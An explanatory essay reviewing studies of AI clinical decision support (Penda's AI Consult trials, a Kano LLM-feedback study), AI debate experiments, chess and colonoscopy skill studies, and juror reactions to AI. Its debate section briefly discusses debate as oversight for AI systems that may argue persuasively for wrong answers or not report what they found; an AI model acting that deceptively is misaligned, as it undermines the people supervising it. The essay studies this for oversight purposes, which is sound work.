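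OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could bias the results, but a trial by people with less stake in the findings is still needed.

### What officers did with red flags

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one of AI Consult's final responses was red. In the comparison group, the system ran in the background and logged its alerts without showing them. During the first month the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts was making little difference to what officers did about the problems flagged.

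Penda had already made the software faster. It then appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others and showed each officer how her rate compared with her peers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed near 40% among the rest. The tool's effect on errors also grew after these changes. In the first month, diagnostic errors were 6.4% lower with the tool and treatment errors 4.3% lower, and neither difference was significant. The headline results therefore come from the software combined with several weeks of active management, and a clinic that only installs the software may not get them.

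Officers using AI Consult also began to trigger fewer red alerts in the first place. The share of visits in which the first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% without it. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that officers were learning to avoid mistakes. Officers may also have learned what to type to avoid the pop-up, especially once managers were watching their rates. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

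Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about patients who had died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. AI Consult logged several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician was in the comparison group and could not see them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. This clinician had the tool, and its alerts recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. However, this happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

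The reviewers judged that both deaths might have been preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. A red alert before a death is weak evidence by itself, because nearly half of all visits produced one. The content of these alerts is stronger evidence, because they concerned the patients' most dangerous symptoms. In three other reports, AI Consult missed the problem, which in one case was a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The reviewers found no case in which its advice caused harm.

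### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda facilities to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

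Research assistants who did not know which kind of officer had treated each patient telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A patient counted as a treatment failure if they came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a harmful prescription. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases were treatment failures.

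Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The table gives odds ratios adjusted for facility and officer. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with AI Consult.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospitalization or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
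| Diagnosis rated appropriate | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Treatment plan rated appropriate | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted ratio indicates fewer failures with it, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while Pipeline contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If failure is more common at some clinics for other reasons, the raw comparison confuses the effect of the clinic with that of the tool. The adjusted estimate is better, but it was not significant (p = 0.13). It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

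Public accounts of the trial were more positive. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which it said was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and listeners could not have told from it that the tool's group had more failures. The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* mentions only the better ratings.

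### Why better ratings might not mean healthier patients

One explanation is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, and few tools halve the rate of anything. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual level of significance, a trial needs roughly

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

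If AI Consult cut treatment failures by 13%, the same proportion as its cut in rated treatment errors in the earlier study, the rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%, and a trial would need about 42,600 patients in each group to detect the difference. The trial's plan multiplied its sample size by 1.5 because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. The same adjustment here brings the total for both groups to about 128,000. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, gave NPR a similar figure of about 139,000.

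Most patients also get better whether or not the officer makes a mistake. About 60% of those in the trial had a fever or an infection, and 98% of the comparison group avoided treatment failure. In the earlier study, raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool. If these failure and error rates are roughly right for the trial's clinics, no more than about one treatment error in 28 leads to a failure that the trial could count. Avoiding seven errors in every 100 visits would then prevent at most 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients, unless the tool is especially good at catching dangerous errors. That difference is well within the trial's margin of error, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

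Some benefits, such as those of treating high blood pressure, would take longer than 14 days to appear. Patients' reports are also an imperfect guide to good care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Someone who expects an antibiotic may be less satisfied with an officer who rightly refuses to prescribe it.

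Officers also ignored many flags. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the officers' choice justified 28.4% of the time. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so these figures reflect how officers respond when they are free to disregard it. "Safe and appropriate" is a modest standard, because advice can be harmless and correct without making an important difference. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the others are seldom wrong.

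The last explanation is that the ratings overstate how much care improved. Officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into their notes, and physicians rated diagnoses and treatment plans from those notes. Sensible advice copied from the model will make a plan look better even if the patient never hears it. The trial found no significant difference in specific decisions about antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescriptions, or the treatment of high blood pressure and malnutrition, though some of these comparisons involved too few patients to rule out an improvement. Officers with the tool did spend about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics, which was more than the model's cost of $0.04 per patient.

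The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network of clinics, so some officers in the comparison group may already have used AI Consult for weeks. If they kept what they had learned, the tool's effect would look smaller than it is.

### A test with physicians who saw the patients

A study in Nigeria gives better evidence on whether ratings of notes can be trusted. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a preregistered working paper, had 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano see two clinicians in turn:

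1. A community health worker examined the patient and wrote a provisional plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered extra tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms.
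5. The physician rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which.

The model gave feedback on every plan, so it had no green tick like AI Consult's. It recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. The health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases and the prescriptions in 54%. In 95% of cases, they said the feedback helped them provide better care.

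The physicians saw almost no improvement in the revised plans. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. These ratings are limited to 450 patients because a software fault in the early weeks had shown the physicians the original plan first. Missing medicines became slightly less common, falling 2.5 percentage points from 38.3%, but tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

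Feedback removed 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. It also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, which found only one extra case of each. The share of patients who got the wrong treatment for these three conditions hardly changed.

Academic physicians later reviewed the notes from 59 cases, which the researchers had picked because the treating physicians had rated the plans as especially harmful or very different from each other. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 15.8 percentage points lower in the revised ones. The treating physicians, who had examined the same patients, recorded a fall of only 3.6 points, which was not significant. Much of the gap seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics valued the extra treatment that the model had suggested, while the treating physicians may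 have thought it wouldn't help with the illness the patient had come in for. The academics may have been right about the long term, and the sample was small and hand-picked. Still, the result should reduce confidence in the Penda ratings, because those also came from physicians who had only read the notes.

Abaluck and colleagues also used GPT-5 to sort the recommendations by whether they would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the treating physician's. Of the suggested changes, 53% would have brought it closer and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed 37% of the helpful changes and 34% of the unhelpful ones, so they could barely tell them apart. Giving the model the physician's fuller description of the patient improved its suggestions about laboratory tests, but most of the problem remained.

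Under the break-even condition for critiquing systems, an objection helps when it is more common for wrong answers than for right ones, or when people can judge its content. The Kano results fit neither case, because the model commented on every plan and the health workers accepted good and bad advice at nearly the same rate. The workers knew that their plans would not affect the patient's treatment, which may have made them less careful than usual.

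### Software that rereads scans

Radiology has a much longer record with systems that look for missed findings. In computer-aided detection for mammograms, the radiologist reads the image first. The software then marks suspicious areas, and she looks again before finishing her report. Researchers can check her final reading against cancers diagnosed over the following year, so they don't have to rely on ratings of the report.

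Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities introduced computer-aided detection software during that time. Afterwards, their radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of women without cancer, down from 90.2%, which meant about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 of these women. The biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. The share of cancers detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the change was not statistically significant.

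Most alarms in screening are false because few of the women who attend have cancer. The study was not randomized, and the software was far weaker than current image models. The results are a reason to count false alarms in any new trial, but they don't predict how a modern system would perform.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares flagging errors with making a recommendation, so they cannot show that challenging clinicians works better than assisting them. The Penda studies compared officers who had AI Consult with officers who had an ordinary electronic record. The Kano study compared the same health worker's plan before and after feedback, and the mammography study compared radiologists with and without the software. If flags reduce errors compared with no system, a screen that recommended a diagnosis and treatment might reduce them by more or by less.

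AI Consult is also partly assistive, because each alert comes with a suggested action. An officer who accepts the suggestion without thinking is following a recommendation, even though she wrote her own plan first. The system's benefits could come from challenging her plan, from the suggested action, or from access to a model with more medical knowledge than she has.

A clinic could separate these by giving every officer the same model. Half would see its proposed diagnosis and treatment as soon as they had entered the history and examination, and the other half would write their own plan and then see alerts. The closest existing evidence, the trial by Everett and colleagues, used written cases. Comparing rated errors in live care would be practical, since the 2025 study needed ratings of only a few thousand visits, but physicians who had examined the patients would have to do some of the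 rating. Comparing treatment failures would probably require even more than 128,000 patients, because failure rates are likely to differ less between two ways of presenting the same model's advice than between advice and no advice.

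## Two systems arguing before a human judge

AI Consult gives a clinical officer one model's view of her plan, and she has to judge whether that view is sound. In a debate, a second system helps with that judgment. One system argues that the man with chest pain has an embolism, the other argues that he has a dissection, and each answers the other's points before the physician decides. Because the systems challenge each other instead of the physician, she doesn't need to start with an opinion.

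Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Because of that purpose, most of the experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign and the judge can question the adviser. The assigned answer is right half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison as a worst case, in which an AI system has learned to sound right whether or not it is. Consultancy is the assistive design closest to debate, but its adviser is much less reliable than most systems a hospital would buy.

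### Why an opponent might help

The argument for debate is that each system is trying to convince the judge, so it has an incentive to expose what the other omits or gets wrong. If the system arguing for embolism leaves out the unequal blood pressures in the man's arms, its opponent gains by quoting them. A single adviser arguing for embolism has no reason to mention them. An unanswered claim also becomes more believable, because the opponent had an incentive to attack it. Neither benefit holds if the opponent can't find the flaw, which is likely when both systems are copies of a model that never learned what unequal blood pressures mean.

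The argument also assumes that, as Irving and colleagues put it, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Someone defending a false diagnosis has to explain away more and more of the patient's chart. But in 2020, when people debated physics puzzles, Beth Barnes and Christiano found that a debater could get around this by building a long argument in which neither side could identify the wrong step, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong.

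Lastly, the judge has to recognize a flaw when the opponent points it out. A physician who didn't know that a torn aorta can cause different blood pressures in the two arms would learn little if the opponent cited those readings. Judges also respond to things other than evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 369 people in which rhetorical style shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, whether or not that side was right. They had selected debates that were likely to show an effect.

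### From no benefit to a ten-point gain

Early experiments used people as debaters because language models were not yet good enough. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story to choose between the two answers. Workers chose correctly more often when they also saw short passages the writers had selected as evidence. Adding the writers' arguments did not improve results further, and a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted them.

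The two sides in that experiment never replied to each other, so it tested only part of the idea. The same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 judges, chosen because they did well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and the selected passages, 72.8% with arguments added, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. None of these differences was significant.

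Michael and colleagues suspected that judges who could skim the story had little need for debaters. They used questions from the same collection of stories but didn't let the judges read any of the text themselves. Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could read the whole story and quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

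Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistakes made in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opposing debater would have had a reason to present that evidence.

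The mistakes in debates had other causes, and some had several. In 46% of them, the debater with the right answer didn't use the evidence well. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument for the right answer, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could rebut the other. Judges were also too confident when they were nearly certain. The experiment scored them on the probability they gave to the right answer, with a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who immediately said "50%" and stopped would have scored −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so by this measure consultancies were, on average, worse than no help.

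The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4 as the debater and the consultant, and debate no longer had an advantage. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often failed to answer its opponent. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers, which made it easy to catch when it was the consultant.

That result is now out of date. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and software chose the most persuasive. The judges, 21 annotators who had practised for weeks, again couldn't see the story. They were right 60% of the time with only the question and two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. They did no better when they could question the debaters than when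 they read a finished transcript.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether truth is easier to defend by running a tournament between 20 versions of several models, with a language model as judge. Models won more often when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was greater for the more persuasive ones. With single advisers, however, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. These results are the best evidence that truth is easier to defend, but the models' training had already made them inclined to be honest, and software checked every quotation in the debates.

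### Claims that people already have opinions about

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people have strong feelings about. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims about it were true. Each judge gave a first answer, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o advisers (debate) or one (consultancy) that cited sources, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

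Most of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream views. Sceptics finished at 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with a consultant, which was not a significant difference. For the mainstream group, the published shares of changed answers show where the advantage came from:

| Judges with mainstream views | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected | 42% | 43% |
| Right first answers abandoned | 36% | 13% |
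| Final accuracy | 55.9% | 71.1% |

Debate was no better than a consultant at correcting judges' mistakes, but it less often talked them out of right answers, which is the main danger of a devil's advocate. The break-even condition for a devil's advocate also applies here. These judges started out right about 64% of the time, so for accuracy not to fall, the share of wrong answers corrected had to be at least 1.8 times the share of right answers abandoned. The ratio was 3.2 with debate and 1.2 with a consultant.

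The most recent study used a much stronger model but produced weaker evidence. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words. There was no hidden text and no system for checking quotations. Each person judged one debate.

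Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant. The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started well below chance, and its members would have risen to about 50% by guessing. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, chance would produce a final gap of nine points or more about a quarter of the time. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

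Their results for groups may be more useful to a hospital. When the researchers combined the verdicts of several people who had read debates, weighting each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When people instead discussed the debate with one another, their accuracy barely changed. The hybrid confirmation tree also relies on independent judgements.

### Information the judge lacks

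The clearest gains came when debaters could read something that the judge could not. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges could read the story themselves, and debate did not help them. Carro and colleagues describe two further experiments, with AI judges, that support the same pattern. In one, debate without hidden information did not consistently beat answering directly, and in the other it helped only when the debaters were better at the task than the judge.

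Judges may benefit more from the evidence that debaters quote than from their arguments. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the selected passages helped but the arguments didn't. Khan and colleagues used a language model as the judge. It was least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with arguments and quotations, and most accurate with quotations alone, because free argument gave the wrong side more room to mislead. If people respond as the model did, evaluative support might provide most of the benefit of a debate in a fraction of the time.

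Comparing debate with consultancy can't show whether rebuttals themselves help, because debate adds both a case for the other answer and rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes a condition that would separate the two. In "double consultancy", the judge reads a full case for each answer but no replies, so any further gain from debate must come from the rebuttals. The judicial protocol is similar, since it gives an explanation for each diagnosis. The human experiments by Michael, Khan, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues compared debate only with a single adviser. The closest thing to a test of rebuttal with human judges is the two-turn experiment, in which accuracy hardly changed after judges saw the counter-arguments.

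### Debate against an adviser that is usually right

An adviser that is wrong half the time makes debate look good. How judges responded to right and wrong consultants gives a rough idea of how they would do with a better one. If an adviser is right with probability a, then

accuracy = a × (accuracy when the adviser is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when it is wrong).

| | Human debaters, hidden story | GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims |
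|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy when the adviser was right | about 88% | 84% |
| Judge's accuracy when the adviser was wrong | 60% | 37% |
| Accuracy with an adviser right half the time | 74% | 60% |
| Accuracy with an adviser right 90% of the time (calculated) | 85% | 79% |
| Accuracy with debate | 84% | 70% |
| How often an adviser must be right to match debate (calculated) | 86% | 70% |

The 88% figure assumes that consultants were right in exactly half the sessions. On the COVID-19 claims, a single adviser would do better than debate if it were right more than about 70% of the time. The calculation assumes that judges would treat a better adviser exactly as they treated the bad one. They would probably trust it more, which would improve its results further as long as it was usually right.

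Debate does badly in this comparison because it discards the system's own opinion. Both sides get equal space, even when the model rates one answer as far more likely. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a language model that could read the stories chose the right answer 92.5% of the time, so the human judges, who were right 88% of the time, might have done better by copying it. Supporters of debate would reply that copying is safe only if the system reports what it has found, and they designed debate for systems that might not. Hospitals more often deal with a system that is usually right but sometimes mistaken. For them, debate makes most sense when the model rates two diagnoses as nearly equally likely, since its preference is then little guide.

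### A decision-maker with the case file

A physician or a criminal court judge can open the file, and in that respect resembles the judges in the experiments that found no benefit. But a patient's record can run to hundreds of pages, and the physician may not have read all of it. A debater that finds the nurse's note about the man's left arm therefore gives the physician new information, even though she could have found the note herself. Checking the quotation takes little time if it links to the original. A verified quotation proves only that the note exists, and the nurse could have misread the dial. The physician can check for that by taking the blood pressures again, an option that no reader of a story had.

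Time is a bigger obstacle. Judges in the COVID-19 experiment needed about 11 minutes for each claim, while the median visit at Penda's clinics lasted 13 minutes without AI Consult. Reading finished transcripts would be quicker. Those in Khan and colleagues' experiment were limited to 900 words, which take about four minutes to read, and they worked as well as live questioning. Four minutes might be acceptable for a bail hearing or a difficult case that a hospital team discusses the next morning, but it is a long time for an emergency physician deciding whether to give an anticlotting drug.

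In all the experiments, judges also chose between exactly two answers, one of them right. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues took questions with four possible answers and kept only the right one and the most tempting wrong one. A hospital can't do that, because nobody knows the right diagnosis in advance. As with the judicial protocol, both diagnoses under debate could be wrong. A knockout tournament could cover four diagnoses in three debates, but the right one would have to win twice. If judges were right 88% of the time in each debate, they would reach the right diagnosis only about 77% of the time (0.88 × 0.88), after reading three transcripts. Irving and colleagues' original proposal let the systems choose which answers to defend. Nobody would then have to pick the two answers beforehand, but two copies of one model may both choose embolism, leaving nothing to debate.

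Some decisions have no right answer. Whether a defendant will reoffend is a question of fact, but how much risk justifies keeping him in jail is a value judgment. Michael and colleagues point out that answering an ambiguous question in the reading experiments meant guessing what its writer had in mind. When a physician asks whether an 85-year-old should have major surgery, the answer depends on what the patient wants from her remaining years, so the debaters would need to learn that before they argued. A debate could still set out the considerations on each side, but researchers could not use accuracy to measure whether it had helped.

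Courts in Britain and the United States have long relied on opposing advocates. Michael and colleagues review critics' arguments that the more skilful lawyer may win with the weaker case, that prosecutors often have more money and better access to evidence than the defence, and that long trials push defendants into plea bargains. Using the same model for both sides would even out the skill and lower the cost, but the prosecution would keep its advantage in evidence, because both copies would be working from a file that the police had largely put together.

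## Effects on users' skills and on responsibility for the decision

Most experiments on decision support end once a person has made a decision with the system's help. The system's design may also affect how well people later decide without help, and how much they are blamed when a decision goes wrong. Hospital software sometimes fails, so the emergency physician will sometimes have to decide without it. And if the man's aorta does turn out to be torn, a lawyer may ask why she overrode the system's objection.

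### The best chess move or a signal to think

Chess suits research on this question because programs play much better than people and can score every move. For *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025) recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, to play full games. Depending on the game, the system showed players the best move at certain critical moments, told them only that the moment was critical, or gave them no help.

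Players who saw the best move improved their immediate move more than players who got only the signal, but they made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Players who got only the signal slowed down and also played better on the following moves. Both kinds of help were better than none. Expert players got over 70% of the recommendation's benefit from the signal alone, while weaker players got less. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes one participant as admitting, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

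The signal is a mild challenge, close to cognitive forcing. It alerts the player that this move matters more than most, without indicating that his intended move is wrong. The result is notable because the program's advice was almost always right, and under the break-even condition, challenging people is a bad idea when a system is that accurate. But the condition covers only the current decision, and a signal could still be worthwhile if the person must then continue without the system's help. For example, a physician who has diagnosed a dissection still has to control the patient's blood pressure and call a surgeon.

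Poulidis and colleagues think that players who saw the best move put in less effort and lost their rhythm. There is another possible explanation. As Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), the best move is best only if good moves follow it, and the player may not find them. In symbols, a chess program recommends the move that maximizes

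immediate gain + V(next position),

where V is the value of the position with perfect play from then on. The player would do better with a move that maximizes

immediate gain + Vₕ(next position),

where Vₕ is the value of the position when he makes the remaining moves himself. Say a sacrifice would win 95% of the time with perfect play but 40% of the time for this player, while a quiet move would win 80% and 60% (all four figures are invented). The program recommends the sacrifice. If he then blunders, he may have been thinking as hard as ever, in a position he didn't understand.

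The two explanations call for different remedies. The system should withhold the move if recommendations make people lazy, but if the recommendations leave people in positions they can't handle, it should recommend a move they can follow up. Either way, the harm appeared within a few moves of the same game, which is too soon to be a loss of skill.

### Twelve weeks with a help button

INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a longer experiment, a 12-week training programme for more than 200 chess students. All received tips at moments the system chose, and half, picked at random, could also press a button for help whenever they liked. Students with the button improved by 30%, and those without it by 64%.

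Students with the help button improved less partly because they played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would have lowered it from 64% to about 49%, which accounts for less than half of the gap. The losses came from requests for help with problems that were hard but within the student's reach. Asking about very easy or very hard problems made little difference. Students knew they were using the button too much, yet their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. The button reduced improvement as much for stronger players as for beginners, but less for students who had already been spending more hours a week on chess.

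In the 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing, one of the designs meant to make people think was a request button, which they had to click to see an answer that would otherwise have appeared at once. In the chess programme, the button gave students answers they would otherwise have had to work out. So adding a button in a hospital will slow physicians down if the system used to show them every answer, but speed them up if they used to work alone. The chess study had no group that trained without AI, so it doesn't show whether the system's own tips helped anyone learn.

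### Explaining the difference between two answers

People may also learn little from a recommendation because its explanation doesn't address what they got wrong. The usual explanation, which Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues call "unilateral", lists everything in favour of the system's answer (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, 2024). A contrastive explanation covers only the points on which that answer differs from the one the person probably has in mind. For the man with chest pain, it might read: "Many physicians would suspect an embolism after a long flight, but an embolism doesn't explain the lower blood pressure in his left arm."

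The researchers tested this on 628 people recruited online, who chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, does little exercise and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommends pilates, but most people would choose resistance training. To produce the explanation, the system takes four steps:

1. A model scores each exercise for Natalie on its intensity, its benefits and the setting she prefers, and picks the one with the highest weighted total.
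2. A second model, trained on earlier people's choices, predicts what a typical person would pick.
3. The system compares the two exercises on each point and keeps the points on which they differ. Here pilates is better for flexibility and resistance training is better for building muscle.
4. A language model turns those points into a few sentences.

People who read contrastive explanations became significantly better at choosing exercises without help than people who read unilateral ones, and their assisted choices were no less accurate. In another version, participants answered first and the system compared its recommendation with their actual answer. They learned about as much and were about as accurate as those who saw the comparison at the start, but felt less competent and less in control. Buçinca and colleagues had expected them to feel this way, because people tend to dislike getting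 advice after they have decided.

The content of the explanation seems to have mattered more for learning than making people commit to an answer. A designer could get much of a critiquing system's teaching value without asking for an answer first, as long as the model predicts users' mistakes well. Predicting mistakes may be harder with physicians than with people choosing exercises. A physician who is considering pneumonia learns little from an explanation of why the patient doesn't have an embolism. People learned less when the system compared its answer with a randomly chosen exercise, but the difference was only marginally significant. The experiment also measured only short-term learning.

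### Colonoscopy with and without the software

Serious loss of skill can take years to appear. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case in which accountants' loss of skill became apparent only when their firm stopped using a program that had managed its fixed assets for years. In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured how well clinicians performed without AI after they had got used to it.

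Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

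An observational study like this can show that detection fell by more than chance would explain and that recorded differences between patients don't account for the fall, but not that the software caused it. The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, so a seasonal pattern, a change in the mix of patients, or anything else that happened at those centres at the same time could have contributed. A comparison with centres that never introduced the software would have helped to rule out some of these explanations.

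Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had similar software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away, covering 5,013 examinations in total (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
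|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase from 31.9% to 39.5% was significant. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill. But the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, so the study cannot rule out a loss of skill in that group. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

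The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the doctors had got into the habit of looking less carefully but could still recognize growths. The main risks for a hospital would then be using the software on only some patients, or the software breaking down.

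Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report better results later among doctors who had trained with such software, but they compared only six people. All of these studies concern assistive software that marks growths while the doctor is looking, and none tested a version that waits until she has searched for herself. The findings are therefore a reason to worry about assistance, but not yet evidence that a challenge would preserve skill better.

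### Disagreeing with a system that was right

When a physician overrides an objection, the hospital's software usually records it. If the objection was right, the record is evidence that she was warned. How much this would hurt her in court depends partly on jurors.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

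| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, with a figure for how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

In every row, the radiologist makes the same mistake and the patient suffers the same harm. Disagreeing with an AI that was right increased the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist by almost 20 percentage points. In a fifth condition, jurors learned that the AI had found the bleed and were also told how often it makes mistakes, which made them less severe, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

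Real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The AI in the study also read the scan itself and wasn't built to object to the radiologist's reading, but jurors would probably see an objection that names the right diagnosis in much the same way. Error rates should matter even more for a challenge design. A devil's advocate objects to every diagnosis, so its objection isn't evidence of an error, but jurors would have to know how it works to realize that.

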